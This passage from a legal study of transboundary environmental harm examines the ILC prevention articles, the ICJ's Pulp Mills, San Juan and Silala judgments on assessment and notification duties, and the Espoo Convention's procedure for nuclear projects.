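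Many members of the Commission opposed compulsory settlement of disputes. Pemmaraju explains that they generally accepted compulsory fact-finding instead, because these disputes tend to depend on evidence about how large and how likely the harm is. Under Article 19, states first try to agree on a method of settlement, such as mediation or a court. If they have not agreed within six months, either can demand a fact-finding commission. Each state names one member, and those two choose a chair of another nationality. If they cannot agree on a chair within three months, either state can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. A state cannot block the inquiry by refusing to name its member, because the Secretary-General can then appoint a single person to conduct it.

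Such an inquiry could test Northland's figure of 1 in 100,000, hear witnesses and visit the site. The states must consider its report in good faith, but the report does not bind them. The report could show that Northland had underestimated the risk, but it could not settle how many jobs justify a given chance of disaster. It might also come too late, since nine months could pass before the inquiry had a chair, and Article 19 does not stop construction in the meantime.

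Articles 9(3) and 18 preserve the affected state's other rights. Southland can rely on treaties and customary law, and can sue if a court has jurisdiction. The Commission's June 2001 draft would have placed a heavier burden on the state of origin to prove that it had complied, and it expressly counted fact-finding among the affected state's preserved rights. Neither passage appears in the final commentary on those articles. The heavier burden would have helped Southland, since Northland holds most of the evidence. Without it, the safeguards answer the objection much better on questions of fact than on questions of value.

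### Status

The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly returned to them several times after 2001. For its 2019 debate, it had reports on states' views and on decisions of international courts and tribunals. In October 2022, its Sixth (Legal) Committee discussed whether to develop a binding framework or keep the articles as non-binding standards. Speakers were undecided, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts*.

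The United States opposed a treaty based on the articles. In *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*, its representative, Bigge (2022), called the articles "positive, innovative steps" but said the Commission had designed them to encourage action in specific contexts. In *AOSIS Sixth Committee Statement on Transboundary Harm*, Challenger (2022), speaking for 39 small island states, stressed their particular vulnerability to transboundary harm and noted that states had still not decided to draft a convention. The subject is not on the committee's agenda for 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Allocation of agenda items to the Sixth Committee*, 2025) or 2026 (United Nations, *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session*).

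Negotiating a treaty could reopen provisions that lawyers already cite as good evidence of custom. Pemmaraju considers the main principles to be customary law now because of later court decisions. He lists due diligence, prior authorization based on a risk assessment, and the duties to inform, consult and negotiate in good faith. He helped write the text, so he is not a neutral judge of it, and even his list omits the six-month reply period and compulsory fact-finding. A state that wants a fixed waiting period or a guaranteed inquiry would be safer securing it by treaty.

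## The River Uruguay pulp mills: notice, waiting periods and building too soon

The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, each state must consult the other before building anything that could affect navigation, the river's flow or the quality of its water. The treaty sets fixed waiting periods and allows either state to take a dispute about it to the International Court of Justice. Argentina sued after Uruguay approved two pulp mills without following the treaty's procedure.

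### Two mills at Fray Bentos

The Spanish company ENCE and the Finnish company Botnia chose sites a few kilometres apart on the Uruguayan bank, near Fray Bentos. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, puts their combined investment at $1.7 billion, the largest in Uruguay's history. Many Uruguayans wanted the jobs and export income. People on the Argentine bank expected no economic benefit and feared for their farms and tourist trade.

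According to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), ENCE gave Uruguay's environment directorate an environmental impact assessment on 22 July 2002. Argentina and Uruguay's joint river commission, known by its Spanish initials as CARU, asked Uruguay for a copy that October and again in April 2003, but Uruguay sent only a summary written for the public. CARU asked for more in August and September, but on 9 October 2003 Uruguay granted the mill its initial environmental authorization. The two presidents met that day. Argentina later maintained that Uruguay's president had promised to wait until Argentina's concerns had been addressed, which Uruguay denied. Argentina received the assessment on 27 October.

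Botnia applied for authorization on 31 March 2004. CARU asked Uruguay for information about this mill too, but received no documents. Uruguay authorized the mill on 14 February 2005, then approved ground clearance in April, a port in July, and a chimney and concrete foundations in August.

In May 2005 the two governments set up a group of technical experts to resolve the dispute within 180 days. It met twelve times, and by 3 February 2006 both sides had declared the talks a failure. By then, Argentine protesters had begun blocking the bridges between the two countries. When Uruguay's president asked the companies to pause in March, ENCE stopped for 90 days and Botnia for ten. Argentina took the case to the Court on 4 May 2006.

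In July 2006, while the case was pending, the Court refused Argentina's request to suspend construction. In January 2007 it refused Uruguay's request for an order against the blockades. *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010* (Maljean-Dubois and Richard, 2017) reports that, between those decisions, a tribunal of the South American trade bloc Mercosur found that Argentina had not shown due diligence over the blockades, but did not order Argentina to remove them. ENCE gave up its site in September 2006, and Botnia's mill began operating on 9 November 2007.

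### The timetable in the 1975 Statute

Articles 7 to 12 of the Statute set out the procedure. The state planning the works first informs CARU, which has 30 days to make a preliminary assessment of whether the works might cause significant damage to the other state. If CARU thinks they might, or cannot decide, the planning state must notify the other state through CARU and include enough technical data for that state to assess the likely impact.

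The notified state then has 180 days to reply, from the date it receives the full documentation. CARU can extend this period for a complex plan. If the notified state does not object in time, the work can go ahead. If it does object, it must say which parts of the plan could cause significant harm, give technical reasons and suggest changes. If the two states do not reach agreement within another 180 days, either can go to the Court.

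CARU takes decisions only by agreement between the two states, but under the treaty a failure to decide also triggers the duty to notify. Uruguay therefore could not avoid notifying Argentina by having its delegates insist that a mill was harmless. Under the 2001 articles on prevention, by contrast, the state of origin makes the first judgement about risk itself. Extending the treaty's reply period, however, does require both states' agreement.

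The table shows when each stage would have ended if Uruguay had informed CARU on the day it received each company's application, both sides had used all the time allowed, and nobody had extended a deadline or complained of missing documents.

| Stage | Time allowed | ENCE mill, starting 22 July 2002 | Botnia mill, starting 31 March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARU's preliminary view | 30 days | 21 August 2002 | 30 April 2004 |
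| Argentina's reply | 180 days | 17 February 2003 | 27 October 2004 |
| Negotiation | 180 days | 16 August 2003 | 25 April 2005 |
| Uruguay's actual authorization | | 9 October 2003 | 14 February 2005 |

On these assumptions, Uruguay could have completed the procedure for the ENCE mill almost eight weeks before it authorized the project. For the Botnia mill, it would have had to wait ten weeks longer than it did. In practice the process might well have taken longer, since a complete assessment is rarely ready on the first day. But the treaty's deadlines alone do not explain why Uruguay bypassed the procedure.

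### Why the companies' information did not count

Uruguay argued that CARU had known about both projects before the authorizations. ENCE's representatives had told it about their mill in July 2002, and Botnia's had told it about theirs by the end of April 2004. The Court held that information from the companies could not replace notice from Uruguay, because the Statute places the duty to notify on the state planning the works. It cited its 2008 ruling in a case between Djibouti and France, where France had to give Djibouti reasons for refusing legal assistance and could not rely on what Djibouti had learned from the press.

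There are also practical reasons for the rule. A company can choose what to disclose and cannot speak for the government that will regulate it. If informal meetings counted as notification, the affected state might not know whether its time to reply had started.

The two governments also disagreed about when the duty to inform arises. Uruguay said that CARU could not judge a project until all the technical data were available, which might be after the initial authorization. The Court answered that CARU needs much less information than Argentina does, because CARU only has to decide whether the plan falls under the procedure. The state must therefore inform CARU as soon as the plan is developed enough for that decision, and in any event before granting the initial authorization, even if the full EIA comes later.

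Argentina was entitled to the full environmental impact assessment before Uruguay decided whether the project was environmentally viable. The Court explained that notice lets the affected state help ensure that the assessment is complete, and then consider the plan with full knowledge of the facts. Argentina might have asked, for example, for more measurements of how the river sometimes flows backwards near Fray Bentos. To act on such a request after accepting an assessment and issuing a permit, Uruguay would have had to reopen its own decision.

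Uruguay replied that its domestic law allowed it to issue the authorizations first. The Court rejected this argument under the customary rule that a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

Uruguay also argued that Argentina had agreed to a different procedure. In March 2004 the foreign ministers had reached an "understanding" that Uruguay would supply information about the ENCE mill and CARU would monitor the water. The Court accepted that the two states could agree to replace the treaty procedure for a particular project. But Uruguay could not rely on the understanding because it had never sent CARU the promised information. The Court also found that Argentina had not given up its rights by joining the technical group in 2005. The press release announcing the group mentioned plants "that are being constructed", which the Court read as a statement of fact, not as consent.

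### No building during negotiations

The Statute does not expressly forbid construction during the negotiations. Uruguay accepted that international law required it to wait until they ended, but argued that it could still do preparatory work. The Court held that Uruguay could neither build nor authorize building until the procedure had ended. It relied partly on Article 9, which allows work to go ahead if the other state has not objected, and partly on the treaty's purpose, since negotiations would be pointless if one side could carry out the plan before they ended.

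The Court treated preparatory work, including the ground clearance and foundations, as part of building the mill. This closes a loophole, because each step on a site makes the project more expensive to move, even before any machinery is installed.

The Lake Lanoux tribunal had required a state to suspend a disputed project only if it had promised to do so. The Court's ruling is compatible with this, since the Court found such a promise in the 1975 Statute. But the Court also said that the duty to suspend work was in keeping with international law generally, because states must negotiate in good faith. That supports an argument that states must suspend work during consultations even where no treaty requires it, although the Court did not have to decide the point.

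### Building while the case was pending

The judges disagreed more sharply about what happened after the talks failed. Argentina argued that once it had objected, Uruguay had to reach an agreement or wait for the Court. It denied that this amounted to a veto, since neither state would have the last word. Uruguay said this rule would let one state block a project essential to the other's development. It cited Article 9(3) of the 2001 articles on prevention, which lets the state of origin proceed if consultations fail.

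The Court agreed with Uruguay that the Statute did not ban construction after the negotiation period, either expressly or by implication. Article 12 allows the parties to go to court but does not oblige them to, and the Court's task is to decide whether a state has complied with the treaty, not to grant or refuse permits. Uruguay could therefore build "at its own risk" from 3 February 2006, even after Argentina had sued.

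Vinuesa (2010), the judge Argentina chose for the case, dissented on this point. He read Articles 9 and 12 together. Article 12 says that if negotiations fail, the parties "shall" follow the judicial procedure, so in his view they had already committed themselves to settling the dispute that way. He thought good faith therefore required them not to start the disputed works until the Court had ruled. Judge Skotnikov, who voted with the majority on the main findings, also thought that Uruguay had to either abandon the project or refer it to the Court. Maljean-Dubois and Richard agree with these critics. They argue that the majority left Article 12 with little effect of its own, because Article 60 already lets either state bring a dispute to the Court.

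Vinuesa's point about the text is fair, but the majority's reading avoids a serious practical problem. The Court gave judgment more than four years after the negotiations failed, and it found no unlawful pollution. Under Vinuesa's reading, Argentina could have stopped the mill throughout that period simply by suing. Few investors would wait so long, so the effect could have been close to a veto.

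The majority's solution works only if the builder actually bears the risk. When the Court refused to suspend construction in 2006, it reasoned that building the mills would not create a *fait accompli*. Payne doubts that anyone could realistically expect a state to dismantle a major project once it is built. She also suggests that outside scrutiny, here by the Court and by the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation, which lent money for the Botnia mill, may improve a project enough to make it acceptable. A quicker judgment, or an interim order limited to the most harmful works, would protect the affected state without stopping every disputed project for years.

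### Waiting periods in the 1997 Watercourses Convention

In 1997 the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses, a general treaty on shared rivers and lakes that took effect in 2014. Its Articles 11 to 19 deal with planned measures, such as dams, canals and factories that discharge into a river. They resemble the 1975 Statute but do not assume that the states have a joint commission.

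Under Article 11, states exchange information about the possible effects of any planned measure. If a measure may have a significant adverse effect, Article 12 also requires the planning state to give timely notice, with the available technical data and the results of any EIA, before carrying out or permitting the measure.

Article 13 gives the notified state six months to reply. If it has special difficulty evaluating the plan, it can extend this by six months on request, whereas Argentina needed CARU, and so in effect Uruguay, to agree to an extension. Article 14 bars the planning state from going ahead during the reply period without the notified state's consent. If no reply comes, Article 16 lets the planning state proceed, provided it respects the rules on equitable use and significant harm. If the notified state later claims compensation, its claim may be reduced by costs that the planning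 state would have avoided if the notified state had objected in time.

If the notified state objects, Article 17 requires consultations and, if necessary, negotiations. The planning state must suspend the project for six months, but only if the notified state asks for this when it objects. A notified state that does not ask may lose this protection, which the Court found to be automatic under the 1975 Statute. With the extension and the suspension, the planning state may have to wait up to 18 months, compared with about 13 under the Statute if nobody extends the deadline.

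Article 18 covers a state that has received no notice but has reasonable grounds to believe it should have. It can request notification, then consultations if the other state refuses, and it can ask for a six-month suspension while they talk. The 2001 articles on prevention have a similar procedure but allow only a request to suspend for a "reasonable" period. Article 19 makes an exception for measures of the utmost urgency, such as works to protect public health or safety. The planning state can then start at once, but it must formally declare the urgency and consult the others if they ask.

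The Convention's standstill ends if negotiations fail, as the Court found under the 1975 Statute. The planning state can then proceed, subject to its duties not to cause significant harm and to share the river equitably. An affected state that still objects will need evidence that those duties have been breached, so the quality of the assessment matters a great deal.

### The duty to carry out an EIA

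The 1975 Statute does not mention EIAs, which were still a new idea when the two states signed it. Article 41 requires each state to protect the river and prevent pollution. The Court held that the meaning of these obligations can develop over time, and that states now had to read them in light of the widespread practice of carrying out EIAs. That practice was so widely accepted that an EIA "may now be considered a requirement under general international law". The duty applies where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, "in particular, on a shared resource". The Court added that a state planning works liable to affect the river had not exercised due diligence if it had not assessed their potential effects.

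McIntyre (2011), in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, sees this as the judgment's real significance, because a customary duty binds every state. Maljean-Dubois and Richard also welcome the ruling, but think the Court left it unclear whether the duty comes from custom or from Article 41. The words "general international law" favour McIntyre's reading, but the evidence behind them is thin. The Court asserted that the practice was widely accepted without surveying it, and Argentina and Uruguay already agreed that the mill needed an EIA. Later cases, beginning with those over the San Juan River, dealt more closely with when the duty arises.

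The Court left the content of an EIA largely to national law, because neither state was a party to the Espoo Convention, a European treaty with detailed rules on the subject, and the United Nations guidelines that Argentina cited were not binding. But it required the state to carry out the assessment before the project goes ahead and to monitor the effects once operations begin, for the life of the project if necessary.

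Argentina made two complaints about the Botnia assessment. The first was that it did not consider other sites. The Court was not convinced, because a later study for the International Finance Corporation showed that Botnia had evaluated four locations in 2003. The company had ruled out La Paloma, for example, because it had little fresh water and was an important habitat for birds.

The second complaint was about consulting people who lived nearby. The Court found no legal duty to do so in the documents Argentina relied on, and found that consultation had taken place anyway. Residents from both countries had attended a hearing at Fray Bentos in December 2004 and submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns. Maljean-Dubois and Richard call this approach "more than minimalistic" and argue that the Court should have looked for the applicable law beyond the texts the parties cited. Their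 criticism is persuasive because a state could formally meet the duty with a weak assessment, and its neighbour would have few agreed standards for challenging it.

### The pollution claims

Argentina also claimed that the mill was polluting the river. It argued that the Statute's precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove that the mill was safe. The Court held that precaution might affect how it interpreted the Statute but did not reverse the burden of proof, so Argentina had to prove its allegations. Uruguay still had to cooperate by providing any relevant evidence it had.

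The Court compared the monitoring data with the limits set by CARU, Uruguayan law and the mill's permit. On 9 January 2008, one measure of chlorinated pollutants in the mill's waste water reached 13 milligrams per litre, above the limit of 6. The Court was not convinced that this was more than an isolated episode. Argentina also alleged that dissolved oxygen in the river had fallen to 3.8 milligrams per litre, below CARU's minimum of 5.6. Uruguay replied that Argentina had misread figures for oxygen demand, which is a different measurement, and the Court found that other monitoring showed levels well above the minimum. It also found no clear link between the mill and the deformed microscopic animals and underweight clams that Argentine scientists had reported.

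The judges found by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations, with Vinuesa and Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma voting against. Al-Khasawneh and Simma (2010), in *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, said they could not tell whether the mill was polluting the river because the Court had evaluated the science in a flawed way. They argued that it should have appointed its own experts or had the parties' experts cross-examined. Some of the parties' experts had addressed the Court as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not question them. The majority also criticized that practice, but still decided the facts on the material it had.

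The Court found no conclusive evidence of harm in the mill's first two years or so of operation, but this does not prove that the mill was harmless. Early notice is therefore more valuable to an affected state, because the state can ask for baseline measurements before construction changes anything.

### A declaration as the only remedy

The judges found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. Only Santiago Torres Bernárdez, the judge Uruguay had chosen, disagreed. Argentina wanted the mill dismantled, compensation for losses in tourism and agriculture, and guarantees that Uruguay would follow the procedure in future. The judges unanimously rejected all these requests. They held that declaring the breach was sufficient "satisfaction", the legal term for a remedy that acknowledges a wrong without money or restoration.

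The Court reasoned that the breach had ended with the negotiation period. Uruguay had been free to build the mill from then on and had not broken the rules on pollution, so dismantling the mill would be an inappropriate remedy for a purely procedural breach. The claim for compensation failed for the same reasons. The Court also declined to order guarantees of non-repetition, because courts presume that a state will act in good faith after losing a case.

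Maljean-Dubois and Richard object that this separates procedure from substance too neatly. Uruguay might have chosen another site or cleaner technology if it had consulted Argentina in time, and nobody can now know whether it would have. They suspect that the Court did not want to disturb such a large investment and chose its reasoning to fit. There is no direct evidence of this, and the unanimous vote against dismantling the mill suggests that even judges who criticized the majority found that remedy excessive. But the Court could have ordered something between a declaration and dismantling, such as a joint review of the mill's permit with Argentina, although Argentina had not asked for one.

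The outcome gives a government little reason to wait if it is confident that its project is clean, but more if it is unsure. McIntyre argues that if a project causes harm, the state's failure to notify or consult will be a key part of proving that it did not exercise due diligence.

In July 2010 the two presidents agreed to have two scientists from each country assess the mill's environmental impact. Argentina thus gained a role in checking the plant almost three years after it opened. The dispute continued, and according to Maljean-Dubois and Richard, Argentina threatened in 2013 to return to the Court after Uruguay decided on its own to allow a considerable increase in the mill's production.

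## The San Juan and Silala cases: when the duty to assess and notify arises

The River Uruguay judgment did not explain how a state determines whether a project is risky enough to need an EIA, or when it must notify its neighbour if no treaty sets a timetable. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) addressed both questions on 16 December 2015, when it decided two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua together.

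The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, and its right bank forms part of the border with Costa Rica. The river divides near the Caribbean. About 90 per cent of the water flows into the Colorado River in Costa Rica, and the rest continues along the Lower San Juan, which Nicaragua was dredging to help navigation. Costa Rica sued in November 2010, arguing among other things that the dredging could draw water from the Colorado and damage a protected wetland. In December 2011 Nicaragua sued over Route 1856, a road that Costa Rica was building beside the river, complaining that soil from the works was washing into the water.

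### The order of the duties

The ICJ's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015) sets out the customary duties in three steps. Before starting an activity that could harm a neighbour's environment, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. If there is, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the affected state and consult it in good faith, where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk.

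Each step has a higher threshold than the one before. The potential for harm is enough to require screening, but only a risk of significant harm requires an EIA. The judges did not prescribe a form for screening, but the state planning the activity must carry it out and base it on an objective evaluation of all the relevant circumstances. They also clarified that the 2010 ruling on EIAs, which referred to industrial activities, applies to any activity that may have a significant impact across a border.

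### Why the dredging needed no EIA

Nicaragua's 2006 study of its dredging plans dealt with Nicaragua's own environment, but it also concluded that the programme would not significantly affect the flow of the Colorado. Experts for both countries later agreed. The Court found that the programme planned in 2006 posed no risk of significant harm to the Colorado or to Costa Rica's wetland. Nicaragua therefore did not have to carry out a transboundary EIA, or notify or consult Costa Rica.

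Costa Rica also relied on the Ramsar Convention, a 1971 wetlands treaty that requires states to consult each other about carrying out their obligations under it, especially where they share a water system. The Court held that this general duty did not oblige Nicaragua to consult Costa Rica about a particular project. During the hearings, however, Nicaragua promised a new study before any substantial expansion of the dredging. It said the study would cover transboundary risks and that it would notify and consult Costa Rica as part of the process.

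In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, Dugard (2015), the judge Costa Rica had chosen for the dredging case, disagreed with the majority about the wetland. He pointed out that Nicaragua had not considered it in any of its planning documents. In 2011 a Ramsar advisory mission reported that changes to the river would alter wetlands in both countries and called for studies before any dredging, though Nicaragua dismissed the report as an unfinished draft. Nicaragua had also scaled down the programme after 2006, and in Dugard's view the majority had used evidence about the smaller programme in 2015 to decide whether the original plan had been risky.

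Dugard's objection to the method is sound. Later measurements of how a river responded to dredging cannot show that a larger programme would have been harmless. But a different method may not have changed the result. Dugard accepted that the risk from dredging was less obvious than the risk from the road, and one of Nicaragua's experts thought dredging would help keep the wetlands supplied with water.

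### Why the road did

Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment when it decided to build the road, and had concluded that such a modest project could not significantly harm a river that already carried so much sediment. But it produced no evidence of this assessment. The judges therefore examined the risk themselves, as it stood at the end of 2010.

The road was to be nearly 160 kilometres long, with 108.2 kilometres beside the river. About half of that stretch was new construction, and about half lay within 100 metres of the water, in some places within 5 metres of the bank. Builders would have to cut into slopes and clear forest in an area exposed to hurricanes and earthquakes, all of which made erosion more likely. The route also crossed an internationally protected wetland in Costa Rica and ran close to another in Nicaragua. The Court concluded that the road posed a risk of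 significant transboundary harm and that Costa Rica should have carried out an EIA before starting work.

Nicaragua did not prove that the road had caused significant harm. Experts' estimates suggested that it contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment. Costa Rica still breached its duty to assess the road's environmental impact, because that duty depended on the risk when it planned the road and not on what happened afterwards.

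### Emergency, later studies and the remedy

Costa Rica argued that an emergency excused it from the duty to carry out an EIA. Nicaragua had occupied a disputed area near the mouth of the river, and Costa Rica said it needed the road to reach police posts and remote communities and to evacuate people if fighting broke out. Costa Rican law allowed an exemption in an emergency. The Court answered that national law helps determine what an EIA contains, but not whether international law requires one.

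The Court also found that the facts did not justify building without an EIA. The road would take years to finish and would serve only part of the area. The dispute over the occupied land was already before the Court, and Costa Rica had not shown that fighting was imminent along the route. Costa Rica had declared the emergency on 21 February 2011, after work had begun. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether a genuine emergency could exempt a state from an EIA or let it postpone one.

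Costa Rica had also produced an environmental management plan in April 2012, a "diagnostic assessment" in November 2013 and a follow-up study in January 2015. The Court held that these could not replace an EIA, because they examined the effects of stretches already built rather than the risk of future harm. They could guide repairs to a badly drained slope, for example, but came too late for the road to be routed away from the river.

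The judges unanimously found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to carry out an EIA. As in the River Uruguay case, the only remedy was a declaration. The Court refused to order compensation or restoration of the site because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. It also refused to order EIAs for future works, since Costa Rica accepted that it must assess risky ones and the Court saw no reason to doubt that it would. By contrast, the Court held that Nicaragua must compensate Costa Rica for material damage from unlawful activities on its territory, including digging channels. A state that breaches its duty to carry out an EIA may therefore owe no compensation if significant harm is not proved.

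### If a state never assesses

Nicaragua had also complained that Costa Rica never notified or consulted it about the road. The Court did not examine this complaint because Costa Rica had not carried out an EIA. But if a state owes notice only after an EIA has confirmed the risk, it can avoid the duty to notify by never carrying one out. It would still be in breach of the duty to assess, but its neighbour might not learn of the project until construction began.

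*Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2015) warned against reading the judgment this way. Donoghue argued that due diligence may require notice earlier, because the state of origin may need its neighbour's help to assess the risk. Only Nicaragua could take samples from the San Juan or authorize Costa Rica to do so, and she found it hard to see how Costa Rica could have assessed the road's impact properly without asking Nicaragua. The two states might also need to discuss how sensitive the river was, or how to conduct the EIA. She did not think the majority had ruled any of this out.

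Her reading makes more practical sense, since the neighbouring state often has information needed for the assessment. But it does not make clear when states must give notice, so a government that wants to delay can argue that its own case did not require early notice.

### One duty or several?

Donoghue and Dugard also disagreed about where the duty to carry out an EIA comes from. Donoghue thought the basic rule was due diligence in preventing significant harm. In her view, a state planning a risky project would be "hard pressed" to explain why it had not assessed the risk, but she was not confident that state practice supported a separate customary rule on EIAs. She doubted even more that custom contained the specific rules on notification and consultation that the majority had stated.

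She urged caution because the Court had limited evidence of state practice. Each country wanted to hold the other to these duties, so neither had reason to cite practice that might count against their existence. The Court was also poorly equipped to survey national laws. She noted that to understand United States law alone, it would have to study legislation, detailed regulations, court decisions and the positions of several government bodies. Treaties with precise procedures came mainly from Europe and North America, while the Rio Declaration, which far more states had adopted, used more general language.

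In Donoghue's view, states must still exercise due diligence where no specific rule exists. She expressly left ultra-hazardous activities out of her analysis, so her caution does not settle what a state must do before it permits an activity that could cause a catastrophe.

Dugard considered the EIA an independent duty under customary law, with due diligence as the standard of care for carrying it out. He feared that if the duty came only from due diligence, a state could wait to see whether harm occurred and then argue that it had never needed to do an assessment. He cited a 2011 opinion by judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, several treaties, and the International Law Commission's finding that some 70 developing countries had legislation on EIAs. This is considerable evidence, although a national law on EIAs does not by itself show that a state feels obliged to study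 effects abroad.

The majority did not settle the disagreement. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, finds that the Court carried an ambiguity about procedural duties and due diligence from its 2010 judgment into this one.

The two judges were closer on what an EIA must contain, and both rejected the idea that national law alone decides this. Dugard accepted that a state may choose the responsible authority, format, timetable and procedure, but insisted that some content is inherent in any EIA. He took this minimum, which includes evaluating effects in other states, from the commentary on the 2001 articles. Donoghue preferred to leave more room for variation, provided the state acts with due diligence. Dugard's minimum would be easier to enforce, because a court could see at once that a study like Nicaragua's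 had not considered the neighbour's wetland.

### Silala: no duty to share every plan

Seven years later, the Court returned to the threshold for notification in a dispute between Chile and Bolivia. The Silala flows into Chile from springs in Bolivia, which are about 0.5 to 3 kilometres from the border according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 December 2022* (2022). Most of Chile's claims no longer needed a decision because the two countries came to agree during the proceedings. The Court still had to decide whether Bolivia should have notified and consulted Chile about several projects near the river (ICJ, *Dispute over the Status and Use of the Waters of the Silala*, 2022).

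Chile argued that Articles 11 and 12 of the 1997 Watercourses Convention reflected customary international law. It read the Article 11 duty to exchange information as covering any effect on the river, good or bad. It based the duty to notify on Article 12's phrase "significant adverse effect", which the International Law Commission had intended as a lower threshold than "significant harm". Bolivia replied that it owed notice only if an EIA confirmed a risk of significant transboundary harm.

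The Court rejected Chile's argument that Article 11 reflects custom. The Commission had cited no state practice or court decision in its commentary on the article, and the judges saw no general practice to support the argument. According to the International Water Law Project's *Preliminary Reflections on the ICJ Decision* (2022), written by members of Bolivia's legal team, this was the first time the Court had clarified the point. On Article 12, the judges held that custom requires no more than the Court's earlier rulings did. A state must notify and consult about a planned activity that poses a risk of significant harm. States that have joined the Convention may still owe each other more under its terms.

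Bolivia's projects fell well short of this threshold. In 1999 it granted a company a concession to sell water from the Silala, but the company never used it. In 2012 a regional governor announced a fish farm, a weir and a bottling plant for mineral water, none of which Bolivia built. It built ten small houses, which stayed empty, and a modest military post, where it said it had taken precautions against pollution. Chile disputed none of this and did not allege that the projects posed a risk of harm. The judges unanimously rejected Chile's claim, though they invited both countries to keep consulting.

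No judge, therefore, would have found Bolivia in breach. Even Bruno Simma, whom Chile had chosen, voted to reject the claim. Charlesworth (2022), in *Declaration of Judge Charlesworth*, objected to how the majority disposed of most of the other claims but fully agreed with its reasoning on the rights and duties of states that share a river.

Moradi argues in *Review of the ICJ's Judgment in Chile v. Bolivia* that the threshold is too demanding and encourages states to act alone. The few empty houses at issue are a poor test of that criticism, but Chile's difficulty in getting information shows why it matters. When Chile asked about the 2012 projects, Bolivia refused to supply information, claiming that the Silala was not an international watercourse, a position it later abandoned. A state in Chile's position may need details of a project to show that the project is risky, but it has no general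 customary right to those details until there is a risk. The 2001 articles on prevention partly solve this problem by letting a concerned neighbouring state demand documented reasons for the lack of notice, but the Court did not apply that procedure in either case.

The judges also said that unless one of Bolivia's projects had posed a risk of significant harm, they would not need to examine whether Bolivia had assessed them objectively. This weakens the duty to screen, because a government that never considers the danger to its neighbour may face no consequences if its project turns out to be harmless.

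### What is now custom

After these judgments, a state can no longer seriously deny that it must assess an activity that risks significant transboundary harm, whether it regards the duty as a separate rule or as part of due diligence. The duty to notify and consult about such a risk is also well established in the Court's case law, although Donoghue doubted the evidence for its precise terms. Customary law does not impose a general duty to exchange information about every plan for a shared river.

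The timing of notice remains uncertain. In its 2022 conclusion, the Court linked notification directly to the risk, without repeating that an EIA must first confirm that risk. An affected state can therefore argue that its neighbour should have notified it even without an EIA. But the Court also quoted the three steps from 2015 with approval, so the state of origin can argue the opposite. The 2025 climate opinion used a similar test of necessity and did not resolve the question. The minimum content of an EIA and the effect of a genuine emergency are also unsettled.

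According to a commentary on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, these procedures were designed for harm between two states. Costa Rica knew which government to notify about its road, but a state whose activity endangers dozens of countries has no obvious partner to consult.

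## The Espoo Convention and nuclear power: Ostrovets, Hinkley Point C and ageing reactors

For its parties, the Espoo Convention settles much of what the San Juan and Silala cases left uncertain, including when a state must notify its neighbours and what its assessment must contain. States adopted it in the Finnish city of Espoo in February 1991 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members range from North America to Central Asia. It took effect in 1997. At the end of 2024 it had 45 parties: the European Union, its 27 members and 17 other states, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Belarus, Switzerland and Canada. Russia and the United States signed but never ratified it.

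The parties agreed in 2001 to open the Convention to countries outside the region, but none can join until the United Kingdom and Armenia ratify that amendment. In June 2026 the EU urged both to ratify it, according to the Council of the EU's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026).

Nuclear power has caused some of the hardest disputes under the Convention. A severe reactor accident is very unlikely but could contaminate several countries, and many reactors may run decades longer than their designers assumed.

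### From the list to the final decision

The Convention lists activities such as oil refineries, large dams, motorways and nuclear power stations. If a planned activity is on the list and is "likely" to have a significant adverse impact across a border, the state of origin must carry out an EIA before authorizing it. The same applies to a major change to an existing activity.

An activity not on the Convention's list can still need an assessment. If either state asks, the two must discuss whether to treat the activity as if it were listed. Hungary wanted such a discussion about a gold mine that Ukraine might reopen near their border. The Implementation Committee, which monitors compliance, saw no evidence that Ukraine had agreed to talk and regarded this as a breach, according to UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023).

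The Committee sets a low threshold for notification. Its established view is that "notification is necessary unless a significant adverse transboundary impact can be excluded". It applied this to a tourist complex planned in Ukraine's Svydovets mountains, 78 kilometres from the nearest border. The Committee accepted that effects abroad were not obvious at that distance, but considered a significant impact possible because the project was large and the River Tisza linked the area to neighbouring countries. It closed the case because nobody was building the complex.

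Under the three steps the International Court of Justice set out in 2015, notification follows an EIA that has confirmed the risk. The Espoo Convention reverses this order by requiring the state of origin to notify affected states as early as possible, and no later than when it informs its own public. The notice describes the project, what is known about its effects abroad and the kind of decision to be made, and sets a reasonable time for a reply. An affected state can therefore ask for particular accidents or sites to be studied while the assessment is still being planned.

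The affected state then chooses whether to take part. If it declines or misses the deadline, the state of origin owes it nothing more under the procedure. If it joins, its public can also comment, and the state of origin can ask it for information about its own environment.

The EIA documents must describe the project, its likely effects and the measures to limit them. They must also state the assumptions behind the predictions and any gaps in knowledge. Where appropriate, they must describe reasonable alternatives, including other sites or technologies and the option of doing nothing. For a power station, this can mean considering whether the country needs the plant.

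Once the documents are complete, the states consult each other about the project's effects, the alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. The state of origin must take due account of the assessment, the comments and the consultations in its final decision, and must send the affected state the decision and the reasons for it. If important new information about the effects emerges before work starts, either state can require further consultation.

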